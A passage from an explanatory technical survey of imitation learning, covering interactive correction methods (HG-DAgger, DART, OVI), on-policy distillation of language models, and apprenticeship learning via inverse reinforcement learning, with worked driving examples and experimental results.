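The takeovers also gave the system a rough way to recognise states it hadn't learned to handle. The learner was a group of neural networks, and the researchers recorded how much the networks' outputs differed whenever the person took over. They calculated a threshold for this difference from the later takeovers. In simulation, the trained policy collided about 12 times as often when it started in states where the difference was above the threshold as in states where it was below.

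HG-DAgger requires the person to notice danger and react in time, and Kelly and colleagues rule it out for tasks where nobody can. It also collects no answers while the learner makes small errors that the person considers safe. DAgger's guarantee assumes an answer in every state the learner reaches, so it doesn't directly apply to HG-DAgger.

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) keeps the expert, rather than the learner, in control during demonstrations. Software adds random disturbances to the controls, which forces the expert to correct them. To set the size and direction of these disturbances, DART trains a policy on the first demonstrations, measures how that policy's actions differ from the expert's, and generates noise with a similar pattern, scaled to the error expected of the final policy. The learner is still trained by behavioural cloning, but the demonstrations now include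 recoveries from the kinds of error it is likely to make.

Four people used DART to teach a Toyota robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. The robot succeeded in 79 per cent of trials, compared with 49 per cent after the same number of ordinary demonstrations. Doubling the noise setting lowered the success rate to 72 per cent, perhaps because the noise made the task too hard for the demonstrators.

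Laskey and colleagues also compared the simulated robots' performance during data collection. On a simulated humanoid, DART's disturbances reduced the expert's reward by 5 per cent. DAgger's policies earned over 80 per cent less than the expert, which could mean many falls on a physical robot. DART still matched DAgger's final performance on this task and three other walking and running tasks. These results weaken the case for letting the learner act during data collection, at least where its errors are small enough to simulate with noise. A robot that makes one large mistake, such as choosing the wrong shelf, will reach states that small disturbances never produce.

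### Collecting recoveries for today's robots

Physical practice still takes a lot of resources. Gao and colleagues' list includes time, equipment, energy and human effort for supervision and resets. But robotics researchers are still collecting corrections. In their 2025 project RaC, named after "recovery and correction", Hu, Wu and others aim to scale up both for long robot tasks. Viano, Moulin and colleagues cite RaC in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), where they discuss how cloning can learn slowly or stop improving even with ample expert data.

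In *InfraVLA*, Vierling, Ramtoula and colleagues (2026) adapted a pretrained navigation model so that a warehouse robot could use the building's ceiling cameras as well as its own. To collect recoveries, they first trained the model on demonstrations, then started the robot near points where the right route depends on what the ceiling cameras show, such as a blocked aisle. If the robot strayed beyond a set distance from the demonstrated path, a supervisor took over and drove it back. They chose the moment of takeover at random between the robot's last step close to the path and the step at which it crossed the limit, so the recoveries begin at different stages of the robot's drift. They kept only the drive back, and these segments made up 20 or 50 per cent of the second stage of training, depending on the task.

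They collected recoveries only near these decision points because pretraining had already covered plenty of ordinary driving. This saves much of the supervisor's time, but the supervisor in these simulations was a route-planning program with a map, not a person. The real four-legged robot trained on demonstrations alone. In simulation, the full system found the named object in every trial, compared with 34 per cent for a robot without the ceiling cameras. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the recovery data from that of the ceiling cameras.

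### A learner too small to copy the expert

Viano and colleagues gave a different reason for asking the expert. Their algorithm, OVI, is designed for a learner that can't represent the expert's policy but can represent the expert's *value function*, Q(s, a). Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and then letting the expert continue.

A value function can be much simpler than its policy. An expert might choose between two equally good actions by some complicated rule based on irrelevant details of the image. A learner that copies the expert has to learn that rule, but the value function assigns both actions the same number. In one example from Viano and colleagues, the learner sees a string of binary digits. With 10 digits, a set of policies that includes every possible expert needs at least 2¹⁰¹³ members, but a family of value functions with two adjustable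 numbers covers all those experts.

OVI starts from the same step-by-step change of drivers as DAgger's proof. Written in terms of reward, it gives an exact equation:

V(π*) − V(π) = Σₕ E[Q(sₕ, expert's action) − Q(sₕ, learner's action)]

where the states sₕ come from the learner's own runs. DAgger's analysis replaces each term with u times the chance of disagreement, so it charges the learner even when both actions are equally good. OVI tries to reduce the terms themselves. It never observes the reward and so doesn't know Q, but it has a set of candidate value functions that includes the right one. It learns a separate rule for each step of the task, beginning with the first:

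1. Run the rules learned for the earlier steps, collect the states they lead to, and ask the expert for an action in each.
2. Start with a rule that chooses every action with equal probability.
3. Find the candidate value function that rates the expert's answers furthest above the current rule's choices.
4. Raise the probability of the actions that this candidate rates highly.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, average the resulting rules, and move on to the next step of the task.

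If the learner and the expert differ little under even the least favourable candidate value function, they also differ little under the true one. The number of questions OVI needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, however complicated the expert's policy is. It grows faster with task length and required accuracy than it does for cloning or DAgger. If the total reward is at most 1, the bound for coming within α of the expert grows as H⁵/α⁴. A variant reduces this to H³/α² questions, but still needs many more practice runs.

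To test this, Viano and colleagues trained expert networks with two hidden layers of 64 units on four standard control tasks, including balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft. The learners had two layers of 2 to 64 units. Each method received either 10 expert trajectories or 10 rounds of expert answers along the learner's own trajectories. They repeated every experiment 50 times. With 64 units, cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks. Both got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI did best across the range of sizes and still performed well with 2 units. An offline method that also uses value functions generally deteriorated faster than OVI.

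Using value functions contributed more to the benefit in balancing the pole and swinging up a jointed arm, while asking the expert questions contributed more in the landing task and in swinging up a pendulum. The experiments used a simplified version of OVI that learns one rule for all steps and also trains on some expert trajectories. The tasks were small, and the expert was a program that could answer any number of questions.

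### Why recordings alone are not enough

Viano and colleagues also proved that no offline method can match OVI's guarantee under the same assumption. A road network illustrates their construction. At each of many junctions, one turning leads straight home and the other leads to a roundabout, and the correct turning varies from junction to junction. Every roundabout has one exit that leads home and one that leads to a dead end, and the correct exit is the same at all of them. The expert knows the correct turning at every junction, so no recording shows a roundabout.

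The expert would also leave any roundabout correctly, so its value function is the same for both turnings at a junction. The learner still doesn't know which of two exits is right, so there are two candidate value functions. If it enters one roundabout and asks the expert which exit to take, it will know how to get home from every junction.

A learner with only recordings has to learn the junctions one at a time. Suppose X rare junctions are equally common and together account for a fraction 8α of all starting points. If the learner has seen fewer than half of them, more than a fraction 4α of its drives start at an unfamiliar one. It has to guess there, so it enters the roundabout on half of those drives and takes the wrong exit on half of the drives that enter. It therefore fails on more than a fraction α of all its drives. Each rare junction appears in a recording with probability 8α/X,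 so the number of recordings needed grows in proportion to X/α.

A cloner that already had a short list of possible rules for the turnings could avoid this problem. The theorem applies when the learner knows only a small set of candidate value functions. Even knowing the reward exactly wouldn't be enough, because the reward shows which states are good but not which actions lead to them. Viano and colleagues proved that a learner that knows the reward can need a number of rounds proportional to the number of states, even if it can question the expert.

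### A larger language model as the expert

Many of the difficulties with human experts disappear when the expert is a program that is easy to query. In *distillation*, for example, developers train a small language model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher, which serves as the expert. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. Training the student on text that the teacher wrote is behavioural cloning. When the student later writes on its own, an odd word choice can lead it into text that the teacher would never have produced.

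In *on-policy distillation*, the student model generates text during training, and the teacher model then gives its own probabilities for the next token at each point. The teacher has the same text as the student and can process a whole passage in one pass. Fatigue isn't a problem as it would be with a human expert, and a bad sentence does no damage. Viano and colleagues' examples of this approach include Agarwal and others (2024) and the Qwen3 technical report.

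Asking the teacher questions should help most when the student can't represent the teacher's policy exactly, which is usually the case because the student is smaller. Viano and colleagues cite a finding by Zhang and others (2026) that on-policy distillation can produce students that are about as accurate as their teacher but have very different next-token probabilities. Similarly, in a small synthetic task, OVI earned as much reward as the expert without its trajectories becoming any more like the expert's. Nobody has yet shown that OVI works for language models, where the student would need to estimate how likely the teacher would be to finish each partial answer correctly.

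The teacher also has to give good answers on text it wouldn't have written. Suppose the student makes an arithmetic slip halfway through a solution. If the teacher would correct the slip, u is small and the student gets an example of recovery. If the teacher would carry on from the wrong figure, the student learns to do the same, no matter how many answers it gets.

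## Inferring a reward and planning with it: the apprenticeship learning algorithm

When nobody can answer the learner's questions and the recordings contain no recoveries, apprenticeship learning relies on a model of the dynamics. A planner uses this model and the inferred reward to choose an action in every state, including states the expert never reached.

Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly after seeing some of an expert's routes. A robot that copies the expert's actions learns to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help at junctions the expert never visited. But if the robot works out that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can apply that preference to any street on its map.

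Atkeson and Schaal had already combined demonstrations with a reward in 1997, penalising a robot arm for any departure from a recorded path. Abbeel and Ng pointed out that this wouldn't work on a motorway, because the traffic is different each time. They wanted to learn a reward that would still apply when the traffic changed.

### Feature expectations

The algorithm starts from a list of k *features*, each a number between 0 and 1 that the learner can calculate for any state. One feature might be 1 when the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise, and another might be 1 during a collision. The designer chooses the features. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert's true reward is a weighted sum of them:

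R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s) = w · φ(s)

The learner knows the features φ but not the weights w. The weights can be negative, and their absolute values add up to at most 1, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1.

The *feature expectations* of a policy π are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The feature expectations μ(π) are a list of k numbers. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the policy's value is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, V(π) = w · μ(π). Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have equal values, whatever the weights. Unlike matching the expert's occupancy, matching feature expectations works only for rewards built from the listed features, but the learner has to match only k numbers instead of one for each state and action.

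The learner estimates the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging each feature's discounted total over the recordings. This requires only the recorded states, whereas training a clone also requires the actions. The recordings can be fairly short, because with a discount of 0.9 the first 44 steps determine each total to within 0.1.

Now suppose the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's. Then for any allowed weights,

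|V(π) − V(π_E)| = |w · (μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

where ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line length. The equality comes from the formula for the value. The next step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the product of two lists of numbers is never larger than the product of their lengths. The last step holds because weights whose sizes add up to at most 1 also have a length of at most 1.

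So the learner doesn't have to find the correct weights. If it matches the expert's k totals closely enough, it does about as well as the expert under every reward of this form.

### Searching for a policy that matches

The number of possible policies is far too large to search one by one. With |A| actions and |S| states, there are |A| to the power |S| deterministic policies. However, standard planning methods can find the best policy for a given reward, and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm uses such a planner repeatedly:

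1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, plan the best policy for the reward with these weights, calculate its feature expectations, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2, inverse reinforcement learning, finds a reward that would explain why the expert didn't behave like any of the policies on the list. Mathematically, this is the problem a support vector machine solves when it separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here one group is the expert's single point and the other is the points for the learner's policies.

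When the algorithm stops, at least one policy on the list comes within ε of the expert, whatever the true reward is. The algorithm can't identify which one without the true reward. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a designer could inspect the policies, never more than k + 1 of them, and pick one that behaves acceptably.

The learner can also avoid the choice by using a *mixture* of the policies. It calculates the weights that bring the policies' weighted average feature expectations as close as possible to the expert's. Before each run, it picks one policy at random, with those weights as probabilities, and follows it to the end. The mixture's feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, so the bound above applies to it.

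Abbeel and Ng also gave a simpler *projection* version, which doesn't need the optimisation in step 2. It keeps a running average of feature expectations, μ̄, and uses μ_E − μ̄ as the reward weights. After planning the best policy for that reward, it moves μ̄ to the point closest to μ_E on the line between μ̄ and the new policy's feature expectations.

In this version, a feature gets a positive weight if the expert collects more of it than the learner's average so far, and a negative weight if the expert collects less. If one of the learner's early policies leaves the road and the expert never does, being off the road gets a negative weight, so the learner can discover that the expert avoids it. A hazard that neither the expert nor any earlier policy has met gets a weight of zero.

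### An example with two lanes

In a simple driving example, the discount is 0.9 and there are two features, "right lane" and "left lane", each equal to 1 when the car is in that lane and 0 otherwise. The road is empty, and the car can stay in either lane or off the road for the whole run. Since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, always driving in the right lane gives feature expectations of (10, 0), always driving in the left lane gives (0, 10), and always driving off the road gives (0, 0). The expert's feature expectations are (8, 2).

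If the projection version starts with the off-road policy, it proceeds as follows:

| Policies planned so far | Running average | Distance from the expert | Next weights (right, left) | Best policy for those weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 8.25 | (8, 2) | Always right |
| 1 | (8, 0) | 2.00 | (0, 2) | Always left |
| 2 | (7.02, 1.22) | 1.25 | (0.98, 0.78) | Always right |
| 3 | (7.59, 0.99) | 1.09 | (0.41, 1.01) | Always left |
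| 4 | (7.26, 1.38) | 0.97 | | |

After two rounds of planning, the learner has all the policies it needs. The nearest mixture is 80 per cent always right and 20 per cent always left, which gives exactly (8, 2). The learner chooses between the two policies once per run, so it drives four runs in five entirely in the right lane and the fifth entirely in the left. The max-margin version would stop here, because no reward gives the expert a higher score than all three policies.

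The running average approaches the expert more slowly because it still includes the arbitrary first policy. The off-road policy makes up 20 per cent of the average after one round and still about 14 per cent after four. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, showed that the projection version is a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, a well-known optimisation procedure. They added "away steps", which take weight off policies that have proved unhelpful. The number of rounds then grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, and the modified algorithm also did better in their experiments.

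The learner never recovered a true reward in this example. Each reward in the table has a single best policy, either always right or always left. The expert's driving would be optimal only if the two lanes were worth the same, and no reward in the table values them equally. The expert may also not be optimal. Perhaps only the right lane is worth anything and the expert sometimes drifts left. In that case the expert and the mixture each earn 8 times the weight on the right lane, while staying in the right lane would have earned 10 times the weight. The guarantee holds whether or not the expert is optimal. Arora and Doshi note more generally that matching feature expectations may not produce an accurate reward, because feature expectations are properties of a policy.

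The mixture also may not drive like the expert. A driver who spends the first two steps of every run in the left lane and then stays in the right lane has feature expectations of (8.1, 1.9), almost the same as the expert's, but the mixture never changes lanes. If lane changes matter, the designer has to include a feature that measures them.

*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) showed how to convert any mixture of policies, which picks one at random at the start of each run, into a single policy with the same feature expectations. In each state, the new policy chooses each action as often as the mixture as a whole would choose it there. For instance, if every run began on the same slip road, the converted policy would take the right lane from it 80 per cent of the time.

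### How many rounds, and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng's first theorem limits the number of rounds. It assumes that the learner knows the expert's feature expectations exactly and has a planner that finds the optimal policy. Both versions then stop after a number of rounds of order

k/((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1 − γ)ε))

The proof is geometric. In the projection version, the weights point from the running average towards the expert. The new policy is optimal for those weights, so it scores at least as highly as the expert, which means that its point lies at least as far in that direction. The line from the running average to the new point must therefore pass closer to the expert. How much closer depends on how far off to the side the new point can be, and that distance is limited because no feature total can exceed 1/(1 − γ). As long as the distance is more than ε, each round multiplies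 it by at most

√k / √(k + (1 − γ)²ε²)

The initial distance is at most √k/(1 − γ), and these two facts together limit the number of rounds. In the lane example with ε = 1, the limit is about 1,060 rounds, whereas the projection version needed four. The Frank–Wolfe analysis also removes the logarithm from the general bound, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (2019) explains.

In practice the learner has to estimate the expert's feature expectations from recordings. The second theorem gives a number of demonstrations that is enough for the final policy to come within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ:

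m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

To prove this, Abbeel and Ng allow an error of ε/2 in the estimate and ε/2 in the search. The errors in the k feature totals combine, so each total must be accurate to within ε/(2√k). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, gives the number of recordings needed for that accuracy.

For the lane example, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,750 demonstrations, which is a lot for two lanes. However, this number doesn't increase with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy. If ε is a fixed fraction of the largest possible total, it doesn't depend on the length of the task either. For a learner that has only recordings and treats every state separately, the worst-case shortfall grows with the number of states and the square of the task's length. Apprenticeship learning scales better because it is given the dynamics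 and the features.

The second theorem also assumes that the demonstrations are independent and that the learner's runs start in the same kinds of states as the expert's. It allows the true reward to differ somewhat from a weighted sum of the features. If the difference from the best weighted sum is at most 0.01 in any state, then with a discount of 0.9 the error is at most 0.1 in each policy's total reward and at most 0.2 in the comparison between the learner and the expert.

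Both theorems concern the average total over runs from the usual starting states. They don't cover a run in which something knocks the car into a state that neither the expert nor the learner would normally reach. The planner still supplies an action there, but which action depends on the weights it was using. In the lane example, a car that is off the road will steer back to the right lane if the learner has drawn the policy for weights (8, 2), and to the left lane if it has drawn the one for (0, 2).

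### Tests on a grid

Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. The learner could try to move in any of four directions, but 30 per cent of the time it moved at random instead. They divided the grid into 64 square blocks and gave each block a 10 per cent chance of carrying a positive reward. Each block had one feature, which was 1 when the learner was inside that block. The expert followed the optimal policy. The max-margin and projection versions approached the expert at similar speeds, though the projection version was slightly faster.

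They then compared the algorithm with three ways of copying the expert, using between 1 and 100,000 recorded runs. The "mimic the expert" method repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen one, and acted at random everywhere else. The other two methods used a single rule for each block of 256 cells. One chose each action as often as the expert had chosen it in that block, and the other always chose the expert's most common action there.

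The apprentice came close to the expert's performance after a few recorded runs, and the copying methods needed far more. The apprentice needed even fewer when Abbeel and Ng told it which blocks carried a reward, though not how much. The two methods with one rule per block did better than "mimic the expert" at first but never reached the expert's level, because a single rule can't describe the best route through a block.

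The theorem's guarantee is much weaker than this result. With 64 features and the discount of 0.99 used here, it requires about 100,000 demonstrations to guarantee a total within 10 of the expert's, when the largest possible total is 100.

The experiment shows how many fewer demonstrations a learner can need when the reward is simpler than the policy. The reward consists of 64 numbers, while the policy needs an action for each of 16,384 cells. But the conditions strongly favored the apprentice. It had the right features and the exact dynamics, and Abbeel and Ng scored it by the best policy on its final list, which a learner without the reward couldn't have identified for certain. The copying methods were also weak by current standards. A neural network would have predicted the action for an unseen cell from the expert's actions in nearby cells.

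Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, ran an independent test on smaller grids with five features. Their own method also infers a reward, but it adjusts the reward until the policy planned from it agrees with the expert's recorded actions. The average difference between the learner's choices and the expert's was 0.047 for Abbeel and Ng's max-margin version and 0.005 for the best-known variant of their own method, which uses natural gradients. When they added random noise to the features, the errors rose to 0.247 and 0.016. They helped the max-margin version somewhat by counting only the best policy it found in 100 rounds. But they measured agreement with the expert's actions, which Abbeel and Ng's algorithm isn't designed to produce, and a policy can choose different actions and still earn the same total reward.

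Neu and Szepesvári also criticised the guarantee because it depends on the scale of the features. Suppose an expert counts a collision as about a thousand times worse than a moment out of the right lane. If the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, the right lane has a weight of about 0.001. With a discount of 0.9, an expert who always keeps right and never collides earns a total reward of about 0.01. A learner that also keeps right but has a discounted collision total of 0.1 satisfies the guarantee for ε = 0.1, yet its total reward is about −0.09. The loss of 0.1 is about ten times the expert's total reward. A designer who doesn't know the right scale can't easily tell how small ε needs to be.

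### Five driving styles

The second experiment used Abbeel and Ng's motorway simulator. There were 15 features: five for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the closest car in its lane. One of them demonstrated five styles of driving for two minutes each:

- *Nice* avoids collisions above all, and prefers the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to leaving the road.
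- *Nasty* hits as many cars as possible.
- *Right lane nice* keeps to the right lane but leaves the road to avoid other cars.
- *Right lane nasty* drives off the road on the right and returns to hit cars in the right lane.
- *Middle lane* stays in the middle and ignores other cars, so it runs into them.

For each style, they ran the algorithm for 30 rounds and chose one of the resulting policies by watching it drive.

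| Style | Time in collision, expert | Time in collision, learner | Time in right lane, expert | Time in right lane, learner | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0% | 0.01% | 59.8% | 60.4% | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 11.7% | 13.3% | 47.0% | 57.6% | 0.234 |
| Right lane nice | 0% | 0% | 70.6% | 74.5% | −0.106 |
| Right lane nasty | 6.0% | 5.7% | 29.1% | 26.7% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.009 |

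The learner reproduced the character of every style from two minutes of recorded driving. This is impressive because the traffic was different each time, and much of what the learner met can't have been in the recording. But the result is harder to interpret because nobody had written down a true reward to score it against, and the selection was made by eye.

Abbeel and Ng observed that the learned weights generally make sense, although their theory doesn't guarantee it. The weight on collisions is clearly negative for both nice styles and clearly positive for both nasty ones. However, it is also slightly positive for the middle-lane driver, who was indifferent to other cars. The nice driver preferred the middle lane to the left, but the learned weights for these lanes are almost identical, at 0.0078 and 0.0077. Using these weights to plan for a different road could produce behaviour that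 the demonstrator never intended.

In *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008) later applied the approach to a robotic car. A path planner for a car park has to balance several objectives, and their algorithm inferred suitable trade-offs from a few demonstrated drives.

### The dynamics were given

In the grid and motorway experiments, the learner already knew the dynamics, meaning what each action would do. Abbeel and Ng say that the grid experiment measured how many demonstrations the learner needed, and that it didn't use those demonstrations to learn the dynamics. The algorithm uses the dynamics twice in every round, first to plan the best policy and then to calculate that policy's feature expectations. If the model describes a dry road and the real road is icy, a policy whose calculated feature expectations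 match the expert's exactly may still make the car slide off the road.

The dynamics also supply most of what the learner knows about recovery. The recordings might show only that the expert spends most of the time in the right lane. The model shows that a car on the grass can reach that lane by steering left. The planner uses both to produce a correction that nobody demonstrated. In the problem of the two vans, a clone lacked this knowledge. The grid experiment isn't a fair comparison of inferring a reward and copying, because the apprentice had information that the copying methods didn't. A learner without a model has to get the same information from practice or estimate it from data.

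### Whether this is still imitation

In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an essay on AI control on Arbital, Paul Christiano argues that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm directly imitates the expert even though it uses a reward. Christiano had proposed a training scheme in which one learner acts and a second, a classifier, tries to distinguish the first learner's behaviour from a human's. Training succeeds when the classifier can't tell the two apart.

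Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has the same structure. Step 2 finds weights that separate the expert from all the learner's policies so far, and step 4 looks for a policy that scores well under those weights. On this reading, the "reward" in each round measures how closely a policy resembles the expert. Later adversarial methods use a neural network to measure this.

Christiano argues that the algorithm can therefore never do better than the expert and will reproduce every quirk that its features measure. In the lane example, the mixture spends a fifth of its runs in the left lane even if the expert only went there by mistake. This argument applies to the mixture, which matches the expert's totals, but the individual policies can do better. If only the right lane counts, the always-right policy scores 10 and the expert scores 8. Abbeel and Ng describe their result as performance comparable to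 or better than the expert's. But recognising the better policy requires knowledge of the true reward that the demonstrations didn't provide.

Imitation can also go wrong when the learner can't do something the expert does. In Christiano's example, a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do. Once the learner has matched the person's score, the star is the only remaining difference, so the next reward may depend entirely on collecting stars. A learner trained on that reward may end up with very few points, although it could have scored as well as the person.

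Abbeel and Ng's final mixing step gives some protection. If the learner can never get a star, policies trained to chase stars don't bring the mixture any closer to the expert, so the mixture can leave them out. The protection is weaker if the learner can get a star only by giving up much of its score. Suppose the expert always gets the full score, which counts as 1, and collects a star in half of all games. The learner can either get the full score without a star, or score nothing and collect a star in 30 per cent of games. The mixture closest to the expert chases stars in about 14 per cent of games. It gives up 14 per cent of the score to reduce the distance from 0.50 to 0.48, even if stars are worth nothing.

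Abbeel and Ng's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the learner can plan well enough in the same environment as the expert. Christiano proposes that the person examine what the classifier has learned and adapt. If the classifier identifies humans by the stars they collect, the person stops collecting stars, and the classifier has to find another difference. With a linear reward, the person might see the problem in the weights. That would be much harder if the person and the learner moved through the game in generally different ways.

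Christiano thinks imitation isn't necessarily limited to human ability, since the demonstrators can use AI systems themselves. Christiano sees a more serious problem in the fact that imitating someone is often harder than achieving the same goal another way.

### How an apprentice can do better than the expert

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, had made a similar complaint about the original algorithm. It guarantees that the apprentice performs about as well as the expert, which also means the apprentice can't do much better. They removed this upper limit by also using knowledge of whether each feature is good or bad. A designer may be sure that collisions are bad without being able to say how much speed is worth compared with safety.

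They define every feature so that more of it is better, for example by replacing "collision" with "no collision". The unknown weights are then all zero or positive, and they add up to 1. Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a game in which the apprentice chooses a mixture of policies ψ and an opponent chooses the weights that make the apprentice look worst compared with the expert. The value of the game is

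v* = max over ψ, min over w, of [w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E]

This value is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it stays the same if the opponent chooses first. The apprentice can then respond with the best policy for the chosen weights, which earns at least as much as the expert does.

It can also be positive. Suppose the expert in the lane example spends 60 per cent of the time in the right lane, 20 per cent in the left lane and 20 per cent off the road, which gives feature expectations of (6, 2). The original algorithm would match these totals and leave the road just as often. If the designer knows that neither lane is bad, the apprentice can use a mixture of 70 per cent always right and 30 per cent always left, which gives (7, 3). Both features are 1 higher than the expert's, so the apprentice beats the expert by exactly 1 whatever the true weights are. The earlier expert, with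 (8, 2), can't be improved on in this way because more time in one lane means less in the other.

Syed and Schapire's algorithm finds the mixture as follows:

1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Plan the best policy for the current weights and calculate its feature expectations.
3. Reduce the weight on every feature, with larger reductions where this policy is further ahead of the expert, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
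4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, and return a mixture of all the policies in equal shares.

Features on which the apprentice lags behind the expert gain weight relative to the others, so the next policy concentrates on them. The required number of rounds grows with log k, compared with k log k in Abbeel and Ng's bound. Zahavy and colleagues note that the number still grows with 1/ε², so their method with away steps is faster when the designer wants high accuracy.

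Syed and Schapire compared their algorithm with the projection version in a small driving simulator. Its three features encoded that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad. One expert drove as fast as possible and didn't care about collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Demonstration | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
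|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast expert | Projection version | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast expert | Game version | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad expert | Projection version | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad expert | Game version | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | Game version | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection version copied both experts exactly, as expected from Christiano's argument, while the game version drove better than either expert. The game version can also run without a demonstration, when it looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable weights.

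With the bad expert, the game version produced the same results as with no expert. The apprentice drove well because the designer had told it which features were good. With the fast expert, the apprentice drove fast, whereas without a demonstration it would have chosen a medium speed. It also had fewer than half as many collisions as the expert.

If the designer doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. The opponent can then choose either sign. When the designer does this for every feature, the value of the game falls to zero and the apprentice goes back to copying the expert.

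## Later methods that match the expert's behaviour through a learned reward

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm guarantees near-expert performance, but it doesn't identify a single reward or policy, and it relies on hand-chosen features and known dynamics. Later methods removed some of these limitations, but usually not all of them. They also differ in how they guide the learner in states missing from the recordings.

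### Judging a reward by the actions it leads to

Neu and Szepesvári kept the planner but judged each reward by a standard borrowed from cloning, namely whether the policy planned from it takes the expert's actions. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose reward weights w and plan with them. This gives Q_w(s, a), the discounted reward for taking action a in state s and then following the best plan.
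2. Turn these values into a policy in which the probability of each action is proportional to exp(βQ_w(s, a)). A larger β brings the policy closer to always taking the best action.
3. In every recorded state, calculate the squared difference between the policy's probabilities and the expert's choices, and weight it by how often the expert was there.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the total, and plan again.

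Step 4 depends on how the plan's values change with the weights. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the derivative of Q_w(s, a) with respect to each weight is the discounted total of that feature that the best plan collects after action a. So if the expert brakes where the planner would have carried on, the update shifts the weights towards the features that braking leads to later.

Unobserved states add nothing to the loss in step 3, but the recordings can still contain information about them. If a sailor always takes the long way round a shoal, only weights that penalise shallow water will reproduce the detour. The planner can then use that penalty to steer a boat that has drifted too close.

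Neu and Szepesvári argued that a model of the environment helps most in states the expert seldom visits, because supervised copying has few examples there. They added that the model could come from data unrelated to the expert. Their experiments support this only indirectly. On a simulated lake of four by four waypoints with changing wind, they counted all the states in which the learned policy differed from the expert's, and their method did better than Abbeel and Ng's max-margin version. But both methods were given a model of the environment, and the experiments did not test supervised copying.

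### Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Choosing actions by their values, one state at a time, can give equally good routes different probabilities. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with three equally good routes from A to B. One route leaves A by its own road, while the other two share a road at first and then divide. The two roads out of A look equally good, so each gets a probability of 50 per cent, which leaves 25 per cent for each of the two routes that share a road. The probabilities can be different on the return trip.

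Ziebart and colleagues assign probabilities to whole trajectories instead. If f(τ) is the list of feature totals along a trajectory τ, then with deterministic dynamics

P(τ) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · f(τ)) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equally rewarding trajectories are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by about 2.7.

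This formula comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Many distributions over trajectories have the same average feature totals as the expert, and the principle is to choose the one closest to uniform. Suppose three routes to a station involve zero, one and two difficult turns, and the recorded trips average half a turn. A driver could match that average by splitting trips equally between the first two routes, or by taking the first route three times in four and the last route once in four. The maximum entropy distribution gives the three routes probabilities of 61.6, 26.8 and 11.6 per cent, so each extra turn multiplies a route's probability by 0.43.

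The learner finds the weights by making the recorded trips as probable as possible. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is simply

(expert's average feature totals) − (model's expected feature totals)

In the station example, a weight of zero on turns makes the three routes equally likely, so the model's average is one turn per trip. The expert's average is 0.5, so the gradient is −0.5 and the weight falls until it reaches −0.83, where the two averages are equal. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee then applies, because the feature totals match. The method also produces a single randomized policy, so nobody has to pick one from a list.

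With deterministic dynamics, this optimisation has no local maxima below the global one, and only one distribution maximises the entropy. An all-zero reward, which makes any behaviour optimal, no longer fits unless the expert behaves as if every route were equally good. But the unique answer depends partly on the entropy rule, not only on the driver's recorded trips. If the driver had alternated between the first two routes, the model would still predict the two-turn route on more than one trip in ten.

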